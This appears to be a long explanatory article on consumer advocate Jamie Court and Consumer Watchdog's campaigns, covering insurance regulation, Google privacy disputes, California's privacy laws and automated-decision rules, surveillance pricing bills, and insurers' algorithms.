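# Jamie Court and Consumer Watchdog's campaigns on AI accountability and OpenAI

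## Who Jamie Court is and how Consumer Watchdog campaigns

Jamie Court (born 1967) is an American consumer advocate and president of Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, that campaigns on insurance, health care, energy, privacy and money in politics. Harvey Rosenfield, a public interest lawyer, founded the group in 1985 as the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights. Court joined in 1994 and became president in 2003. He has a history degree and a background in community organising, and he learned to campaign by fighting insurance companies. Consumer Watchdog has since used the same methods on data collection, insurers' algorithms, self-driving cars and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

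Court's own story, as told in News & Review's *Who's behind the curtain?* (2003), starts with a car he could not afford to insure. He had voted for Proposition 103, a 1988 California measure meant to lower premiums, and then watched insurers spend millions of dollars challenging it in court. After leaving Pomona College in 1989, he raised money door to door to enforce it. He then worked with homeless people in Los Angeles. When the county planned welfare cuts, he bused in hundreds of people from Skid Row and signed each of them up for the two minutes of public comment that the law guarantees.

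Court's first large campaign at Consumer Watchdog was for patients' rights against health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that also control which treatment their members can get. Every day he faxed lawmakers the face and story of an "HMO casualty of the day". He dumped a truckload of pinto beans at an industry conference to mock the "bean counters" who overruled doctors. In 1996 he and Rosenfield, with the California Nurses Association, put a patients' bill of rights before the voters, and it lost with 38.7% of the vote. The legislature then took up much of its agenda. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Interview with Jamie Court, Executive Director with FTCR* (2003), Court called the resulting 1999 reform the toughest in the nation because it let patients sue an HMO for unlimited damages.

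Court has written three books: *Making a Killing* (1999, with Francis Smith), about HMOs; *Corporateering* (2003), his general case against corporate power; and *The Progressive's Guide to Raising Hell* (2010), a campaign manual. His official Consumer Watchdog biography also credits him with leading the campaign behind California's recent regulation of oil refiners.

### The argument of *Corporateering*

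Court made up the word "corporateering" for a company putting its commercial gain above individual, social and cultural gain. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that he has nothing against for-profit corporations that compete and don't cheat. He objects when a company steps outside the market and takes something that was never for sale. His main examples are private information, which companies sell without permission, and the right to a jury trial, which customers sign away in contracts that send every dispute to a private arbitrator. He adds children's attention, when companies market to them in school, and ordinary people's time, since a company can leave a customer on hold for an hour without penalty but charges a fee when the customer pays a bill late.

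Court then explains why people put up with this. He starts with a 1971 memo in which Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards a Supreme Court justice, urged the US Chamber of Commerce to win back influence over universities, the media and politicians. Court says business did so by paying for think tanks and publicity that discredited everyone able to check it: "greedy" trial lawyers, "corrupt" union bosses, "elite" environmentalists and "big" government. The public came to believe that regulation raises prices and that free markets look after themselves. As evidence, Court cites his group's failed bill to require state approval of HMO premiums in California. Liberal Democrats in the Democratic legislature answered that regulation wouldn't solve the problem. He attributed this partly to industry donations and partly to sincere belief.

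In their review *Corporateering*, Russell Mokhiber and Robert Weissman take Court's argument to imply that failing to regulate corporations leaves them free to regulate people. This is the strongest idea in his book, because it answers the usual defence of free markets by appealing to the same value, individual liberty. Court's history is weaker. He told Norman Oder, in the interview *Corporateering* (2003), that corporations served only a commercial purpose until about 1970. But Californians adopted the ballot initiative, his own favourite tool, in 1911, largely because the Southern Pacific Railroad had so much power over their legislature.

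Court favors disclosure that burdens the company. Under a "three strikes" bill that his group backed in 2003, a corporation convicted of one felony would have had to announce the conviction in newspaper advertisements. A second conviction would have brought a large fine, and a third would have ended its right to do business in California. The bill did not become law. He distrusts disclosure that leaves the work to the customer. He told Oder that if a bank may sell financial data until someone objects, people have no privacy unless they take great pains to claim it. He also conceded to News & Review that people don't read contracts, which is where the arbitration clause appears.

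Court grew more sceptical of self-regulation over time. In 2003 he still hoped that public shame would make companies compete over how well they treated people, with the good ones putting pressure on the bad. He also took up automated decisions early, telling Oder that credit scoring was a "black box" that determined who could get insurance or a cheap car loan, and promising to expose some of the formulas. By December 2010 he wanted legislation. His *Los Angeles Times* op-ed *Invading Our Privacy on the Internet* (2010) named Google and Facebook as companies that tracked people daily without explicit consent, and backed a "do not track me" setting in every browser. Such a setting asks each website not to track the visitor, but the website can ignore the request. Court argued that companies making billions from tracking were unlikely to honour it unless Congress made them. If Congress would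 not act, he wrote, California should, through its legislature or the ballot box.

He compared the idea to the national "do not call" list, which had not ruined American commerce. The comparison is a good answer to predictions of economic harm, but it makes enforcement look too easy. People recognize an illegal sales call at once, and in 2003 Court was advising them to collect $500 for each repeat offence. But they usually never find out that a website is tracking them in secret.

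Court accused Google of carelessness, whereas *Corporateering* had described a deliberate strategy. In *Jamie Court: Browser Beater*, a 2011 profile on Consumer Watchdog's site, he called the company "Engineers Gone Wild" and described people who had not checked their inventions against the law or social custom.

### The tools, in the order a campaign uses them

Consumer Watchdog's slogan is "Expose. Confront. Change." Its campaigns normally begin with a fact that will embarrass someone. In 2002 and 2003, the group campaigned for a bill requiring banks to get customers' consent before sharing their personal data. Court bought politicians' Social Security numbers on the internet for $26 each and published some of the digits for those who refused to vote for the bill. Herb Wesson, the speaker of the state assembly, had the Highway Patrol investigate Court. Court said this proved his point about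 how much politicians valued their own privacy.

Publicity of this kind costs little money, but it doesn't force anyone to act. The group usually then petitions a regulator to write or change a rule, or files a complaint asking it to enforce an existing one. If the agency can't or won't act, the group finds a legislator to sponsor a bill, and it will accept part of what it wants. In 2002 Governor Gray Davis vetoed its bill on corporate whistleblowers, objecting to the six-figure personal fines for employers who kept quiet about fraud. In 2003 the group returned with a version that kept the whistleblower protections but dropped the fines, and it passed.

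Consumer Watchdog's Legal Project brings class actions, in which a few customers sue on behalf of many, over overcharging, false advertising and similar abuses. It is harder for a campaign group to sue in its own name, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered some harm. In 2014 a federal appeals court threw out Consumer Watchdog's challenge to a stem cell patent for this reason.

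The ballot initiative comes last. It is a proposed law that California voters can put on the ballot by petition and pass without the legislature. The sponsor sends the text to the state attorney general, who writes an official title and summary. The sponsor then has 180 days to collect signatures. An ordinary law needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8%. Either passes with a simple majority of the vote. The legislature cannot amend or repeal the law without voter approval unless the initiative allows it.

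The threat of a ballot initiative can produce a law before anyone votes. In 2003, Chris Larsen of the online lender E-Loan helped gather signatures for a financial privacy measure, and banks and insurers then reluctantly accepted a bill they had fought for years. The bill was weaker than the measure the sponsors had drafted, and Consumer Watchdog complained that it gave too much away. Court still wanted to press on, telling a reporter, in coverage the group collected, that "the ballot initiative should go forward". Davis signed the bill in August 2003, but Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy* page carries reports from the same period that Congress might override it.

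### Proposition 103 and the right to intervene

Rosenfield wrote Proposition 103 after insurance lobbyists had killed a similar bill in the legislature. His campaign had about $2.9 million. Court puts the industry's spending against it at $80 million, but the figure in other accounts is $63 million. Insurers also put three rival measures on the same ballot. Voters passed Proposition 103 in November 1988.

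Proposition 103 ordered a rate cut of at least 20% and told car insurers to base premiums mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. Its procedural rules matter more for Consumer Watchdog's later work. Insurers must get approval from the state insurance commissioner, whom voters now elect, before they change a rate. If an insurer requests an increase of more than 7% for home or car insurance, a consumer can demand a public hearing. Anyone may join the case as an intervenor without showing the personal harm that a federal court would require. An intervenor who represents consumers and makes a "substantial contribution" to the decision can claim reasonable fees for lawyers and expert witnesses, which the insurer pays in a rate case.

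The fees let a small nonprofit continue this work long after the election by keeping staff who can challenge the actuarial assumptions in insurers' rate filings, which few members of the public could do for free. The legislature can amend Proposition 103 only by a two-thirds vote and only to further the measure's purposes, but insurers can also go to the ballot. In 2010 Mercury Insurance spent $16 million on Proposition 17, which would have let insurers set prices based on whether a driver had kept up continuous coverage. Consumer Watchdog sent a man in a chicken suit to the legislative hearings, and voters narrowly rejected the measure although its backers had outspent the opposition twelve to one.

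Whether the law has saved people money is disputed. The Consumer Federation of America estimated in 2008 that it had saved Californians more than $62 billion. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research group, concluded in 2023 that drivers would have been nearly $25 billion better off without it. Both figures depend on a guess about what premiums would have been without the law, and the wide gap between them is a reason not to rely on either.

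### The campaign against Google

Consumer Watchdog began Inside Google, its first long campaign against a technology company, in 2008. John Simpson led the research. He was a former deputy editor of *USA Today* who had answered the group's advertisement for a "hell raiser". The Rose Foundation, a California grant-maker, funded the research.

In May 2010 Google admitted that the cars photographing streets for Street View had also recorded data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks, and called this a mistake. Simpson's team went to the home of Jane Harman, a member of Congress from California, and checked whether the Wi-Fi there was open to the same kind of collection. The test could show only that Google's cars might have picked up Harman's data, but it made the problem personal for a legislator, much as the Social Security numbers had.

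In September, Consumer Watchdog rented a 540-square-foot screen in Times Square to promote a cartoon of Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, as an ice cream man who gives children free cones and takes their personal information. Court said the aim was to show how out of touch Schmidt and Google were on privacy. Google rejected three search advertisements the group tried to buy for the video, and Court and Simpson protested to Schmidt in a letter that Consumer Watchdog (2010) made public. By then the cartoon had received more than 300,000 views in a week. Some technology journalists thought the cartoon was unfair.

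Officials in Washington were also listening to the group. Daniel Weitzner (2010), in *Remarks by Daniel J. Weitzner, Associate Administrator for Policy Analysis*, told its privacy conference on 1 December that the consumer movement was rising to the challenge of new technology. The same day David Vladeck, head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that the agency would recommend, but not require, a "do not track" function in every browser. In 2011 Consumer Watchdog backed a California bill to make companies respect "do not track" requests, but it failed. In 2013 the state passed a milder law that requires websites to say how they respond to these requests, the kind of disclosure Court distrusts.

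Court wanted Congress to question Schmidt under oath about Street View. Schmidt appeared before a Senate panel in September 2011, but the subject was competition. In 2012 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Google $25,000 for obstructing its inquiry. It found no clear breach of the law in the data collection itself, but reported that a Google engineer had written the code on purpose. In 2013 Google paid $7 million to settle with more than 30 states. Simpson called the sum "pocket change" in a statement preserved in Calitics' *Tag Archives*. Court had also claimed that Google broke wiretapping law, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that customers could sue on that ground.

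Consumer Watchdog's objections to settlements are clearest in the dispute over Apple's Safari browser. In 2011, after complaints about its Buzz social network, Google promised the FTC not to mislead users about privacy. It then got around Safari's privacy settings to place advertising cookies, small files that let a company recognise a browser. The FTC settled in August 2012 for $22.5 million without requiring Google to admit wrongdoing. Google said that the cookies had collected no personal information and that the FTC's case rested on an outdated help page. Consumer Watchdog asked the federal judge to reject the deal, arguing that the fine was too small to matter to Google and that a company that had broken a promise should not be able to deny liability for it. The judge approved the settlement that November.

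Simpson went back to the regulators in 2015. Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Project Timeline* records that the group petitioned the FCC in June to make Google and Facebook honour "do not track" requests, and that the FCC rejected the petition in November. In July the group complained to the FTC that Google let Europeans, but not Americans, ask it to remove outdated or irrelevant search results about themselves. Google had commissioned a report that advised it to limit that right to Europe, and the group had already dismissed the report as a publicity stunt.

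Google did change some of its products during these years. It gave users a dashboard of their data in 2009 and encrypted Gmail by default in January 2010. The Gmail change came within a day of Google's announcement that hackers in China had attacked it, so Consumer Watchdog probably deserves little of the credit. The group never got a general rule against tracking from any federal body. Court had already named the alternative in 2010, and in 2020 California voters passed a privacy initiative, Proposition 24.

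### Money and critics

Consumer Watchdog is funded by donations, foundation grants, legal fees and intervenor fees. Its opponents have criticized all of these sources. *Is ConsumerWatchdog.org Going Broke?* (2012), a press release from a hostile website, described the group as funded largely by secret donations, special interest money and fees from the state insurance department. The last claim is misleading for rate cases, where the insurer pays the fees, though policyholders may well bear the cost in the end. A stronger objection is that the fees give the group a financial reason to contest rate filings and defend the system that pays it. The requirement that intervenors make a substantial contribution limits this incentive but does not remove it.

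The press release also quoted Rosenfield's sworn court statement that the group had "extremely scarce resources" and could not afford election lawyers. Consumer Watchdog's *Our Team* defends the group more broadly, saying its work has saved Americans billions of dollars.

Critics also point to trial lawyers, who gain when it is easier to sue. Trial lawyers and Consumer Watchdog campaigned together in 2014 for Proposition 46, which would have raised the limit on pain-and-suffering damages in medical malpractice cases. Voters rejected it by about two to one. Court had answered such attacks long before in *Corporateering*, which describes the "greedy trial lawyer" as a figure business invented to discredit people who sue it. That may be fair as history, but it doesn't show how much of the group's money comes from lawyers, and the group does not publish a list of its donors. The *Los Angeles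 Times* raised the same problem in 2017, when it reported on the group's close financial ties to political consultants. Charities have no legal duty to name their donors publicly, but Court regularly begins his campaigns by asking who is paying whom.

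## Changing the law on personal data and automated decisions

Consumer Watchdog sought a general rule against tracking through its Google project, but federal regulators never adopted one. The group's next chance came in California, where Simpson spoke for it on the state's 2018 privacy statute and Court on the 2020 ballot measure. Justin Kloczko, a former newspaper reporter who covers technology and privacy for the group, has written about the later rules and bills.

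### The CCPA and Proposition 24

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, paid for the campaign, which collected more than twice the signatures it needed. He agreed to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a similar law in time. Lawmakers did so a few hours before the deadline (IAPP, 2018).

Simpson supported the deal, although the bill was weaker than the initiative. He said in Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Bill’s Progress in California Senate is Victory for Consumers* that the initiative had "provided the leverage" for a compromise. He also noted in Consumer Watchdog (2018) that a ballot campaign costs both sides tens of millions of dollars, and that the legislature can more easily correct a law it wrote itself.

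The CCPA lets Californians find out what personal information a business holds on them and whether it sells that information. They can get a copy, have the data deleted, forbid its sale, and sue over some data breaches. A business can't refuse to serve someone who forbids the sale, but it can charge that person more if the difference reflects the value of the data.

Simpson had welcomed how easily the law could be amended, but this soon became a problem. In November 2018 Consumer Watchdog and five other groups warned legislators about coming industry bills in a memo, CALPIRG and others' *Proposals to Weaken the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2018). By 2020 Consumer Watchdog had counted 18 bills to amend the law and said six of them would have gutted its main provisions.

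Mactaggart went back to the voters that year with Proposition 24. It lets people limit how a business uses sensitive information such as their health, race or precise location, whereas the CCPA had only let them stop its sale. It also gives them a right to correct errors and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (the privacy agency), with $10 million to write and enforce rules. The legislature can amend the measure by a simple majority, but only to further its purposes. Consumer Watchdog knew this kind of clause from Proposition 103, and in endorsing Proposition 24 it relied on the court rulings that had stopped legislators from weakening the earlier law.

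*California's Prop. 24 Splits Privacy Advocates* (Rosenblatt, 2020) quoted Court calling the measure "the toughest privacy law in America" and saying the state was spending nothing on privacy enforcement at the time. Consumer Reports also supported the measure. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California, the Consumer Federation of California and Mary Ross, who had written the CCPA with Mactaggart, opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, stayed neutral because it saw partial steps forward and some steps back.

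The official voter guide prints the opponents' case alongside the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 24*. They objected that the measure kept "pay for privacy", which makes privacy a right that poorer people cannot afford. They also said it would let companies ignore a browser's signal not to sell data, take data from residents' devices when they left the state, and make workers wait longer to learn what their employers held on them.

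Consumer Watchdog had a good answer about the browser signal. Every company would still have to obey it, and a company that dropped the "Do Not Sell" notice from its website would lose the right to charge objectors more. Court's reply to the worry about leaving the state, that it was "ridiculous", was weak. The opponents were largely right about pay for privacy, because a company that kept the notice could still charge objectors more. Four years later, Kloczko (2024), in *Surveillance Price Gouging*, described the same clause as an apparent loophole that lets companies use people's data to set their prices. Simpson's 2018 summary said the clause limited the price difference to the data's value to the consumer, but the version Kloczko quoted refers to its value to the business, which is a much easier test for a company to meet.

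Proposition 24 passed with 56% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. The agency has since done some of what Consumer Watchdog wanted. In November 2024 it adopted rules that make data brokers, which trade in information about people they may never have dealt with, disclose whether they collect reproductive health data. Kloczko praised these rules in Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions*, but he was much less happy with what the agency did about algorithms.

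### Writing the rules on automated decisions

Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules on people's rights over automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), software that makes decisions about people from their personal data. The proposition did not define the term. In its endorsement, Consumer Watchdog had told voters to expect a great deal from these rules, including access to the logic behind Google's ad targeting and Facebook's news feed.

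The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) came close to that. They defined automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as any computer technology that used personal data to carry out a decision, replace a human decision-maker, or "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", which meant producing output that a person used as a key factor in a decision. A business would have to assess the privacy risks of using ADMT for a "significant decision", meaning one about lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, jobs, health care or essential goods such as groceries. People would also have the right to be notified, to get an explanation and to opt out.

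On 8 March 2024 the agency's board voted 3–2 to move the draft towards formal rulemaking. The chair, Jennifer Urban, voted for it with Vinhcent Le and Jeffrey Worthe. Mactaggart, whose initiative had created the agency, voted against it with Lydia de la Torre.

Mactaggart thought the definition was far too broad. Consumer Watchdog reported his example of a loan officer who looks at several computer outputs and then decides. He called it "crazy" that the draft could treat this as an automated decision. According to IAPP, he told the board that nearly every business under the CCPA would have to assess its risks, when the agency should concentrate on the most dangerous uses. The draft went further than Colorado's rules or Europe's data protection law in some respects. By November he was the only member voting against the package, and he complained that regression analysis, a standard statistical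 method, would count as ADMT while an ordinary spreadsheet would not.

Mactaggart also expected lawsuits. De la Torre had warned in March that a court might strike down the rules and take away the authority that voters had given the agency. A year later, Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) quoted Mactaggart predicting that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties". KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* also reported a fear that technology companies would persuade Congress to replace California's protections with weaker federal ones.

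Business groups made a legal case for narrower rules. In *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce argued that Proposition 24 never mentions artificial intelligence and lets the agency regulate only privacy. It also argued that because the legislature had considered and dropped a bill requiring impact assessments for automated decisions, the agency's five unelected board members should not impose them by regulation. The Chamber wanted a much narrower definition of automated decisions that would exclude any decision a person is able to overturn.

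The point about authority is serious, because some of the draft dealt more with bias and accuracy than with privacy. But the Chamber's definition would have left the rules with little effect, since a company can give somebody the power to overturn almost any decision. The Chamber's appeal to elected lawmakers also looks weaker given Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025). In February 2025, 18 legislators sent the agency a critical letter on official letterhead, and the lead signer, Jacqui Irwin, confirmed that the Chamber had drafted it.

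The board began cutting back the draft rules on 4 April 2025. Later that month Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to urge further restraint, warning of "substantial costs". The agency published a narrower text on 9 May. By then its first director, Ashkan Soltani, and Le, the board's strongest supporter of broad rules, had both left. Soltani had complained that about 90% of the comments came from lobbyists and advocacy groups, many of them from industry. The board, including Mactaggart, adopted the rules 5–0 on 24 July.

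The agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions. In Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*, Kloczko wrote that a grocery company, for example, could use customers' income, location and order history to choose who gets the fastest delivery in an emergency, and that the rules would not stop it. The agency also dropped behavioural advertising, so the rules no longer provide the look inside Google's ad targeting that Consumer Watchdog had promised in 2020.

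Kloczko also objected that the California Privacy Protection Agency had "scrubbed" artificial intelligence from the text. The agency replied to a similar complaint that its definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation in the specified way, whatever a company calls it. The loss of the duties attached to those references matters more than the loss of the references themselves. Businesses no longer have to assess the risks of using personal data to train a system merely because the system could generate deepfakes or run a large language model.

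The change to the definition of ADMT had the widest effect. The adopted version covers technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Software substantially replaces a human decision when a business uses its output without human involvement. According to IAPP, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

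Suppose a retailer's software gives each of 400 job applicants a score out of 100, and a manager signs off the list of people to reject. The applicants' rights depend on the wording and on what the manager actually does:

| What the manager does | March 2024 draft | CalChamber's proposal | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has power to overrule the scores but approves the list without opening an application | ADMT | Not ADMT | ADMT |
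| Understands the scores, reads every application and can overrule, but gives the score most weight | ADMT | Not ADMT | Not ADMT |
| Does the same, but treats the score as a minor point | Not ADMT | Not ADMT | Not ADMT |

Kloczko feared that companies would keep humans in the process "in name only". In Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, he wrote that the opt-out now seemed to apply only when software fully replaces a person's judgment. He overlooked the words "substantially replace", which mean the rule still covers the manager who rubber-stamps the list. TechEquity, a California group that works on technology and economic fairness, raised the case of Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim. The rule would probably also cover decisions reviewed that briefly.

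His worry makes more sense as a point about enforcement. Under the March draft, an investigator would have asked how much the score counted. The investigator must now also find out what the manager read and understood, and rejected applicants can't see any of that. The retailer first decides whether its own process counts as ADMT. If it decides the process doesn't count, it sends no notice, and the applicants may never learn that there was a score to challenge.

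Kloczko also wrote in July that the agency had changed "facilitate" to "replace" after the last comment period. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records no substantive change after the May text, and Mondaq (2025) shows that the May text already had the new wording, so the public did have a chance to object. Many privacy advocates did. EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* (2025) said the coalition was "deeply disappointed", but the agency kept its text.

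The cuts did not satisfy businesses, and CalChamber (2025) still predicted significant harm to the state's economy. The agency estimated the cost of the whole package at $4.8 billion over ten years, down from $10 billion, and the benefits at $282 billion. Most of those benefits would come from cybersecurity audits and risk assessments reducing crime, so the estimate doesn't show whether the ADMT rules are worth their cost.

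State lawyers approved the package in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the ADMT requirements, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Proposition 24 had protected the statute against a hostile legislature but could not stop the agency from interpreting it narrowly.

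### The evidence on surveillance pricing

Surveillance pricing means using a customer's personal data to set the price that customer is charged. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which the price changes for everyone with supply and demand. Consumer Watchdog took up the subject in Kloczko's December 2024 report, which combined news stories about other companies with a small test of its own.

In the test, two people requested rides from the same company at the same time, with the same starting point, destination and route. One person paid $5 more than the other on Lyft and $1 more on Uber. According to the captions under the Lyft screenshots, one phone had less battery left. Battery level may have affected the price, since an Uber data scientist said in 2016 that people with low batteries accept higher fares, though Uber denied using that information. Kloczko wrote that the reason for the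 gaps was unclear.

The two pairs of rides show that two customers can see different fares for what looks like the same trip, but not that personal data caused the difference. The phones belonged to different people with different accounts, and fares may change from one second to the next. To test whether a low battery raises the fare, Consumer Watchdog would have had to request many pairs of rides, swap the battery levels between the same two phones, and check whether the phone with the low battery still got the higher fare. In December 2025, the group's *Consumer Alert Details Uber Example of Surveillance Pricing* added one more pair of Uber fares, just over a dollar apart.

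Consumer Reports ran a much larger test in 2026, with volunteers pricing rides on both services. It found big price differences and judged 12.4% of the advertised discounts to be fake, but it did not dispute the companies' statements that they do not personalise base fares. Uber told the Miami Herald that two trips with the same pickup and drop-off points are not identical, because the driver may have to drive further to reach the passenger for one of them.

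Some of the cases Kloczko collected are stronger. Target's app raised the price of a television from $499.99 to $599.99 when a shopper entered the store's car park, and the company later paid $5 million to settle a California case. But the legal problem was Target's failure to disclose the lower price. The report also repeated the common but mistaken claim that the travel site Orbitz charged Mac users more. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels, and the company denied charging them more for the same room.

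Kloczko's proposals were modest. Companies would have to tell customers when personal data affected a price, and customers could ask for the "standard" price, set without that data. Shoppers would have had to do most of the work themselves, the same weakness Court had criticised in bank privacy notices 20 years earlier.

### AB 446 and AB 2564

In early 2025 California Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced AB 446, which Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Would Be Illegal Under Newly Proposed California Bill* described as an outright ban on surveillance pricing. The group co-sponsored the bill with Consumer Reports and the United Food and Commercial Workers, a grocery workers' union.

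Retailers and the Chamber argued that shoppers would lose discounts under the ban. At an Assembly hearing, reported in Privacy Daily's *California Assembly Committee Advances Surveillance Pricing Bill*, the Chamber's Robert Moutrie said that it did not oppose a ban on using data to raise prices. It objected that the bill let customers sue, which would force companies to defend their discounts in court. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, replied that a ban on increases alone would be easy to evade. A company could raise the listed price for everyone and then use personal data to decide who got a discount, so customers who got none would in effect pay a personalised increase.

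Ward amended the bill to exempt loyalty schemes, discounts for groups such as students and veterans, and offers open to anyone who met published conditions. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 10–2, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Passes Out of CA Senate Judiciary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which decides many bills out of public view, then narrowed it to cover only price increases at grocery stores. Ward refused to pursue the narrowed bill. In Consumer Watchdog's *Industry Disinformation Kills Surveillance Pricing Bill*, Kloczko blamed misunderstanding of the bill, and the group accused opponents of running advertisements that ignored the exemptions.

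Ward tried again in 2026 with AB 2564. Consumer Watchdog supported the bill but claims to have co-sponsored only AB 446. TechEquity co-sponsored AB 2564, according to KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026), though the headline is wrong about the outcome. AB 446 had covered both goods and services until the Appropriations Committee narrowed it. AB 2564 covered only goods sold by retailers, so it would not have applied to the Uber and Lyft fares that Consumer Watchdog repeatedly cited in support of it.

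The new bill gained exemptions as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly's *AB 2564 (Ward)* (2026), it had two main ones when it reached the Assembly floor, one for differences in cost and one for discounts offered on equal terms under published conditions. The August text in CalMatters' *AB 2564* (2026) also allowed rewards for past purchases and discounts for first-time visitors, for people cancelling or renewing a membership, and for goods left in an online basket. For most of these offers, the retailer had to treat everyone in the same position equally and could not combine the fact that qualified a customer with other personal data.

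These exemptions answer most of the argument about lost discounts. In June, the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in its *Surveillance Pricing Update* (2026) that the bill "does not preserve discounts", which was too sweeping even for the version then before the Senate. State senator Chris Cabaldon made a similar claim on the last day, saying that small and medium-sized retailers would no longer be able to offer discounts. But a small shop could still have taken 20% off everything or emailed a coupon to its mailing list.

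The bill would have banned some discounts, though, such as coupons offered to shoppers whose browsing history and estimated income suggest they won't buy without one. Some of those coupons go to people who would otherwise find the product too expensive, and Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear* did not address what they would lose. Kloczko did give a reason to doubt that such targeting works well. When he asked data brokers for their files on him, he received hundreds of pages of guesses, and one broker had his race and income wrong.

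The enforcement provisions weakened as the number of exemptions grew. AB 446 had relied on lawsuits by customers. Early versions of AB 2564 let public prosecutors seek civil penalties, but customers could sue only for a court order and their legal costs. The August text contained neither provision and would apparently have left enforcement to the state's general consumer laws.

LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026) records narrow support for the bill in both houses. The Assembly, where it needed 41 votes, passed it 42–21 on 27 May, with 17 members not voting. The Senate, where it needed 21, passed an amended version 22–14 on 31 August, the last day of the session. The Assembly had until midnight to agree to the Senate's amendments but never voted on them.

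A new bill would have to start from the beginning in 2027. The California Retailers Association hoped to begin with "areas where there is genuine agreement", as reported in Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*. If that means banning only data-driven price increases, the sponsors will have to answer Bauer-Kahan's objection.

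## Challenging insurance algorithms and self-driving cars

Under Proposition 103, California car insurers must submit their pricing methods to the state insurance commissioner for approval, whereas retailers can set personalised prices without approval. Consumer Watchdog can challenge the insurers' methods before the commissioner. Companies that run self-driving cars need state permits, and the law already forbids false advertising and makes manufacturers liable for defective products. In both industries, the group has spent much of its effort asking officials to use their existing powers.

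### How insurers set premiums

A car insurer estimates how much a driver will cost it in claims. It sorts past customers by characteristics, compares their claims, and adjusts a base rate to match. A characteristic can predict claims without having much to do with driving. If engineers have filed fewer claims than cleaners, the insurer may give the next engineer a discount, even if the real reason is that engineers tend to live on quieter streets.

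An insurer can also set prices using information that doesn't predict claims, such as whether a driver compares prices. Suppose two drivers are each likely to cost $900 in claims, and the insurer adds $300 for expenses and profit. Based on risk alone, both should pay $1,200. But if one of them never compares prices, the insurer could charge that driver $1,300 and still keep the customer. This is called price optimisation, and it is a form of surveillance pricing when it relies on personal data.

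The Consumer Federation of America led the national campaign against price optimisation. In February 2015 Dave Jones, then California's insurance commissioner, told insurers that the practice was unfair discrimination under state law and ordered them to remove it from their rates. Insurers elsewhere argued that they had always considered how customers would react to an increase, and that the models only made this judgement more consistent. That is a reasonable defence of how far they raise rates overall, but it doesn't justify charging two equally risky drivers different amounts.

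Consumer Watchdog had more trouble with discounts based on occupation and education. In February 2019 it joined civil rights and community groups in petitioning Jones's successor, Ricardo Lara, to end them. Later that year, Lara's department found that drivers in poorer areas were less likely to get these discounts. It drafted limits, but the rules stalled. Insurers said their claims data supported the discounts. They also had a legal argument from Proposition 103 itself, which lets them sell group policies whatever the members' occupation. That permission is harder to apply to a category the insurer made up than to a real group that buys insurance together.

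Insurers have a better case on telematics, the use of a phone app or in-car device to record braking, speed and time of travel. California lets an insurer use such a device to check mileage but not to score how someone drives, and Consumer Watchdog has defended this limit on privacy grounds. An insurer can surely learn more about a driver from hard braking than from a university degree. The group wants premiums to depend on driving and insurers to know less about their customers, but these goals partly conflict on telematics.

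Consumer Watchdog's largest recent dispute over an insurance model concerns home insurance. In December 2024 Lara let insurers base rates on computer models of future wildfire losses. Previously, they had to average their past losses over at least 20 years. Consumer Watchdog called the models "black boxes" and argued that Proposition 103 entitles the public to see how insurers calculate rates. Insurers answered that past losses understate the danger in a warming climate, and Lara's department said experts would review each model. The insurers are probably right about past losses, but that doesn't justify keeping the models' formulas secret.

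### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Algorithms can also decide whether an insurer pays a claim. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. When they didn't match, it sent the claim to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch of claims without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

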